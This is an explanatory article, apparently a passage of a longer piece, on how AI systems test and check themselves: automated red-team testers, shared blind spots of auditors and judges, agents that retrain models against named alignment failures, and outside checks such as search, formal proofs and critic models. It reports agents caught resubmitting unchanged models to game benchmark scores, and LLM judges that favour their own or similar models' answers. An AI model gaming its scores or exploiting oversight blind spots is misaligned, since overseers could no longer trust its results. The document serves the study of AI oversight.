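A tester can also waste tries by repeating itself. Liu and colleagues trained one tester against a target that never changed, and 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. At that rate, only about 137 of 1,000 tries would use other tactics. If a failure occurs on average once in 1,000 tries with those other tactics, the tester would miss it 87% of the time.

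Users may often encounter failures that the tester rarely looks for. Full Fact's questions about British rules, for example, were ordinary requests for information, which a tester focused on disguising harmful requests might never make. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a related warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

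### When tester and target share a blind spot

Using the same model as tester and target can make $q$ lowest where the target is weakest. A model writes inputs that its training has made likely, so if its training data contained little about a situation, it will seldom write tests for that situation and will also have learned little about how to handle it. Confident errors are even harder to catch. If a model has learned the wrong founding year for a museum, it has no particular reason to ask about the year, and a judge built from the same model would mark the wrong answer as correct.

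An August 2026 experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues gives direct evidence for this. They studied activation oracles, which are models trained to describe what is going on in another model's activations. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026), they built one oracle from a version of the open model OLMo-2 fixated on Italian food and another from a version fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but caught the other model's. The same thing happened with 20 models that each had a secret word. These oracles read activations and don't write tests, but the result shows that an auditor can inherit a quirk and become worse at detecting it.

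*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if companies relied on AI agents to establish that new models are safe, the agents could produce a badly misleading case for safety without any of them trying to deceive. A version for general readers, with the same title, explains that agents with the same weights, training and data tend to make correlated errors, so ten agents that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Human researchers share biases too, so replacing the agents with people would reduce the problem but not remove it.

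A differently built tester can help a great deal, even with the same number of tries. Suppose the model's own copy proposes some failure with probability 0.00001 and another company's model proposes it with probability 0.001. If each makes 500 tries, the chance that both miss it is

$$0.99999^{500} \times 0.999^{500} \approx 0.60,$$

compared with 0.99 if the copy makes all 1,000. If the other model has the same low probability, the chance stays at 0.99. Petri 2.0's use of auditors and judges from different companies helps for this reason, and it also limits the effect of judges that favour their own model's text.

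Developers can also make a single tester search more widely by giving it more reward for inputs that differ from its earlier ones. Liu and colleagues got a similar effect without this diversity reward by continually training the target to resist the attacks that worked, so the tester had to find others. With this training, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics, which gives rare ones less weight, rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

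The original model would also have been unlikely to write the new attacks. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher for text that a model gives a lower probability. It rose from 8.62 for the repetitive tester to 24.74 for the self-play tester, so the average probability that the original model gave each token fell from roughly 12% to 4%. These probabilities multiply over a whole prompt, so self-play must have greatly raised $q$ for some kinds of attack. But the tester earned rewards only for harmful replies and wrong refusals, so it had no incentive to look for other kinds of failure.

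People can add situations that a model would rarely test by itself. When someone writes a seed idea about such a situation, the software runs it every time, which raises $q$ for that situation from a tiny number to nearly 1. Anthropic says that most of the work on Petri's seeds goes into listing possible behaviours and scenarios, including ones that aren't yet plausible, and that real incidents and talks with colleagues are among the best sources of ideas. No published comparison shows how many failures these human ideas find that a model's own ideas would miss.

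Seeds help only with problems that someone thinks of or considers worth testing. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten self-audits by AI companies that had promised the US government in 2023 to test their models before release. The audits focused on stopping hostile users in hypothetical scenarios and left out real uses in education, creative work and public policy. The companies also relied on AI models to estimate the effects on people.

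Shieh and Monroe-White argue that testing for attacks overlooks several kinds of harm: demeaning portrayals of a group, unfair distribution of opportunities, and worse service for some users than for others. A teacher who asks for a story about a good student isn't attacking the model, so a test for attacks wouldn't reveal that the model keeps giving the good student the same kind of name. Running more tests from the same list of scenarios wouldn't reveal it either. The review covers what companies chose to test up to 2025, and doesn't measure how many harms those tests missed.

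### Fixing a fault that someone has named

Once someone has defined a failure and built a test for it, AI agents can do much of the work of reducing it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as flattery and political bias by retraining a model with little human involvement. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported trying this on ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and overconfident answers.

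For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how it did. A monitor checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agent never saw. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

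$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

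The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a goal. For the two failures most closely related to blind spots, they closed 39% for concealing uncertainty and 40% for making claims that a source doesn't support. The target models differed, so these figures don't reliably rank the failures by difficulty. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents.

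For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They also started 30 agent runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one.

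In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and Petri scored the results on all ten failures. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. This is close to a complete self-improvement loop, in which models from one family find and correct faults. But people chose the ten failures, and the score doesn't cover any others.

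The monitors detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues consider new and rare failures a separate difficulty. If a failure has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. The researchers suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from the record of earlier generations, but they haven't tested this.

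### Choosing what to examine

Deciding which faults deserve a test is harder to automate, partly because the decisions are harder to grade. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this skill, the judgement of research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart while feeling strongly confident about both. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

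Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

The human figure applies only to clear cases. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed on proposals for the same question just 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgements, and requiring a two-point difference raised it further. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with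 more time and tools.

Part of the models' difficulty came from following the prompt too closely. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and models were told not to focus on how well it did so. When two proposals answered the same question, models still based their choice on how well each answered it in 42% of their written justifications. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. A similar habit could weaken a self-audit, because a model that sticks to the question it is given is unlikely to point out that a different question matters more.

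Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and measured how well they designed experiments and interpreted the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power of the best human expert to reach the same score. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

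*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did much worse on concrete approaches. Because the test rewards predicting what researchers will do, however, a model could score well by proposing popular topics and still miss a problem that the whole field neglects.

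*TASTE* has a related weakness because it counts disagreement with experts as an error. If the experts share a blind spot, a model would lose points for correctly disagreeing with them. This probably doesn't explain the low scores, though. Some models changed their stated preference by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, which has no bearing on their merits.

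## What do outside checks catch that self-checks miss?

If a model has learned the wrong founding year for a museum, rereading its answer can't correct the error, but checking the museum's founding charter could, because the date on the charter doesn't depend on the model. Outside information can raise the repair rate by exposing errors the model would not have found, and lower the damage rate by confirming right answers the model might have changed.

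### Searching for evidence

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a search engine helps ChatGPT correct its own answers. ChatGPT answered a question, then wrote search queries to check its answer. For each query, the software returned up to 400 characters from the top web page. ChatGPT used this evidence to critique and revise its answer, for up to three rounds. For comparison, the researchers used the same prompts but had ChatGPT write the "evidence" itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions from each question set.

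| Questions | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search | With search, only wrong answers revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |

Search accounts for most of the gain on all three sets, but the model still spoiled some right answers. The last column shows the results when the answer key was used to leave right answers alone, so the difference between the last two columns is roughly the share of answers that revision spoiled. On AmbigNQ, revision spoiled 7.6 of the 51.8 points that were right, a damage rate of about 15%, and fixed 17.8 of the 48.2 points that were wrong, a repair rate of 37%. By the break-even rule, search-based revision at these rates would lower the accuracy of any model that started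 above about 72%. The scoring required an exact match, so some of the "spoiled" answers may only have been reworded.

A search result shows only that a page contains a statement, which may be false. If a much-copied web page gives the wrong founding year for the museum, a search may return several copies, and the model will have more reason to be confident in that year.

### Running code

Running a program shows whether it crashes and what it outputs, while someone reading the code can only predict both. Gou and colleagues had ChatGPT solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs. Revising the programs raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2% when the model could see the results of running them, and to 77.0% when it could not. The small difference makes sense, because a program that adds two numbers it should have multiplied still runs without error, and its output exposes the mistake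 only to someone who knows what the output should have been.

Passing a test shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval. Of these, 1,519 passed the benchmark's original tests, but only 1,270 passed a larger set of tests for the same problems. At least 249 programs, about one in six of the 1,519, therefore had a fault that the original tests missed. When a model writes its own tests, it may also misread the task and put the same misreading into both the program and the tests.

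### Checking proofs by computer

A formal proof can cover every possible input. A person or model states a property in a precise formal language and writes a proof of it. A proof checker such as Lean then uses fixed rules to test whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Unlike the language model that graded DeepSeek's proofs, the checker isn't affected by who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. An unreliable model may need many attempts to produce a proof that passes, but its unreliability doesn't make an accepted proof any weaker.

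Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years. During the project, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The proofs cover 239 entry points for fuzz testing, a method that runs a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that the program exits normally, with no crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Inputs of that size can contain about 500 million bits, so there are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs, and fuzz testing could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

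However, the guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that those entry points don't reach. It applies to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system, so it holds on a real machine only as far as that model is accurate. A program that never crashes can also still give wrong results, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could pass.

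Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into formal languages, mainly Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells formal verification, agree that this is a very effective way to find bugs, but say that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. A proof about the translation applies to the original only if the translation is faithful. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the difficult part is now choosing the right model of the software and the right property to prove.

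In mathematics, it is sometimes easy to check whether a formal statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to check, but anyone with some training can read the statement. When Anthropic used Claude to formalise the proof, Lean checked the steps, and a separate comparison confirmed that the formal theorem was the intended one. A full description of what a piece of software should do can be far longer than the theorem's statement, and may never have been written down.

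### A valid proof of the wrong property

Vempaty and colleagues show that a program can be verified and still give wrong answers. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In Dafny, a programmer can give a piece of code a postcondition, a statement that must be true of every result. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a good postcondition would be that the result is in the list and no other number in the list is larger. A weak one might be that the result is at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the weak postcondition, so Dafny accepts it, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

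The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a method from an earlier study. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. The model probably copied the form of the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition either. Dafny had still checked other things, such as that the programs would finish running. The 1.9% figure understates how many programs had a meaningful postcondition, because it excludes good ones written directly into the code.

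They then tested their own system, which accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to the specification. It produced 1,545 fully verified Rust programs for a set of competition problems, and 229 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. On an easier set, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed. Some failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but incomplete specifications are another obvious possible cause, since the same model writes both the specification and the program. If the model misses an instruction to ignore capitalization when sorting names, it can leave that instruction out of both and still prove that the program meets the specification.

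A program can also be correct while its proof establishes too little. Of the 1,316 verified competition programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed stricter checks. One of these tests whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs. This check needs examples of right and wrong behaviour from outside the system, so even with a perfect proof checker, someone has to supply evidence of what the user wanted.

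### Do models favour their own answers?

A second model is easier to use than a proof checker and can review almost any kind of text, but it may be biased if it is a copy of the model that wrote the text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) reports that models rated their own texts above texts that human annotators considered equally good. All three models in the study could identify their own writing more than half the time. When the researchers trained a model to become better or worse at this, its preference for its own writing rose or fell correspondingly.

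Later studies questioned how much of this is favouritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises earlier designs, including Panickssery's, for drawing the judges and the models they judged from the same pool, so each judge compared its own answers with those of a different set of models. A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified another explanation. A judge is most likely to favour its own wrong answer on questions it finds hard, where it might pick any wrong answer. The researchers therefore took cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse, and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from a different model. If $s_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the better one, and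 $s_{\text{other}}$ is the probability that it votes for the substitute, then

$$\text{self-preference} = s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}}.$$

On academic multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%. Subtracting the roughly 42% it gave other models' wrong answers leaves a self-preference of 23.3 points. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers and other models' almost the same probability (35.5% and 35.2%). Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this subtraction. In a rerun of Panickssery's summarisation test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own inferior summaries.

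After the correction, some larger models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, still favoured their own answers. But Llama-3.3-70B gave a 42% probability to wrong answers it hadn't written, probably because it often couldn't tell which answer was right. Using a different model as the reviewer would avoid the favouritism, but it wouldn't catch these errors if that model had the same gap in its knowledge.

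### Two checkers with the same weakness

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 4% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.2$). If they miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing and 20% still get through. For anything in between, let $m$ be the share that each checker misses and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. Then

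$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m$ at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6, this is $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16$, or 13.6%. The table shows what happens to 100 errors.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by the first checker | Of these, caught by the second | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

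If the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0.6, a second checker that catches 80% of errors in general would catch only 32% of those the first one missed. The 32% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to pay for a second review.

Different language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

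The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed, while $\rho$ describes how often they fail together. Both matter to a reviewer. A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that does correspond to $\rho$. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right. The measure therefore takes the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, $a$, and compares it with the share $a_0$ that would occur by chance:

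$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

For two models that are each 90% accurate, $a_0$ is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When two models have the same error rate, $\kappa$ equals the correlation in the two-checker formula. Goel and colleagues refined $\kappa$ to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

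Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, so choosing a judge from a different company may help less than it once did.

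Combining many models doesn't necessarily correct their blind spots. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports a benchmark on which a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right. Agreement was also uninformative when three coding models predicted whether their attempts would succeed, because they were usually wrong together.

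### Disagreement with a different kind of model

A checker that learns differently and from different data might have different blind spots. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by comparing two systems that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and the other was XGBoost, a program that combines many simple decision trees. XGBoost had learned from 8,000 hospital admissions, while the language model saw four worked examples in its prompt.

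Qwen's stated confidence was close to 94% whether it was right or wrong, so the confidence was useless for finding errors. The researchers' figures for 300 patients give these counts.

| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen right | 196 | 9 |
| Qwen wrong | 51 | 44 |

The two models disagreed on 60 patients. Sending those 60 to a doctor would expose 51 of Qwen's 95 errors, while reviewing 60 patients chosen at random would expose about 19. Disagreement is a far better warning of error than Qwen's own confidence.

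It would still miss the 44 patients on whom both models were wrong. If the errors were independent, that number would have been about 17. The two-checker formula, adjusted for unequal error rates, gives a correlation of about 0.5, which is high for two such different systems. But both models used the same records, and if a record lacks the information needed to predict an injury, changing the model won't supply it.

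Dasula and colleagues also compared the models' reasons. Qwen listed the five features of a patient's record that mattered most to its prediction, such as a laboratory result, and a standard method calculated the top five for XGBoost. The researchers then trained another program to estimate whether Qwen was right, using the differences between the two lists and both models' confidence. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence, and the calibration error fell from 0.254 to 0.080. A simpler version had an even lower calibration error, 0.043, but an AUROC of only 0.55, much like the hypothetical Model A.

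Another part of the experiment shows that outside evidence can change a model's explanations without much improving its accuracy. When the researchers added XGBoost's five features to a prompt with no worked examples, Qwen's explanations moved much closer to XGBoost's, but its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. With worked examples in the prompt, the same information raised accuracy from 68.3% to 75.3%. Qwen's stated confidence hardly changed in either case. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have overestimated how much the evidence improved Qwen's accuracy.

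Qwen was right for 64.8% of the patients on whom XGBoost was most confident, 73.8% of those in the middle group, and 54.3% of those on whom XGBoost was least confident. These figures don't fully support the researchers' claim that Qwen fails most often where XGBoost is most confident, although the group where XGBoost was least confident had only 35 patients. The study covers one small language model and one medical task, and Qwen's list of features may not reflect how it made its predictions. XGBoost alone was right for 82.3% of patients, and switching between the models according to confidence did no better, so the comparison is most useful where people have a reason to rely on the language model anyway.

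### Critiques for human reviewers

People can also act as an outside check, but they may need help reviewing long or technical work. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of computer code for human reviewers. For much of its training, people deliberately inserted bugs into programs for it to find. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also described bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

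An invented fault wastes a reviewer's time, and if the reviewer believes it and changes correct code, it also adds to the damage rate. Code reviewers have some protection, because a critique can include an input that is supposed to make the program fail, and they can run it. A critique of a legal argument or a research plan seldom comes with such a test, so the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise a false criticism. This is hardest on the work they needed help with.

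Critiques can also affect what a reviewer misses. A person who reads only the lines that a model has flagged will miss everything the model missed. In the two-checker example, at least 20% of errors would then get past both. A reviewer who reads the work before seeing the critique is more likely to find errors that the model missed, but this takes as long as reviewing it without help.
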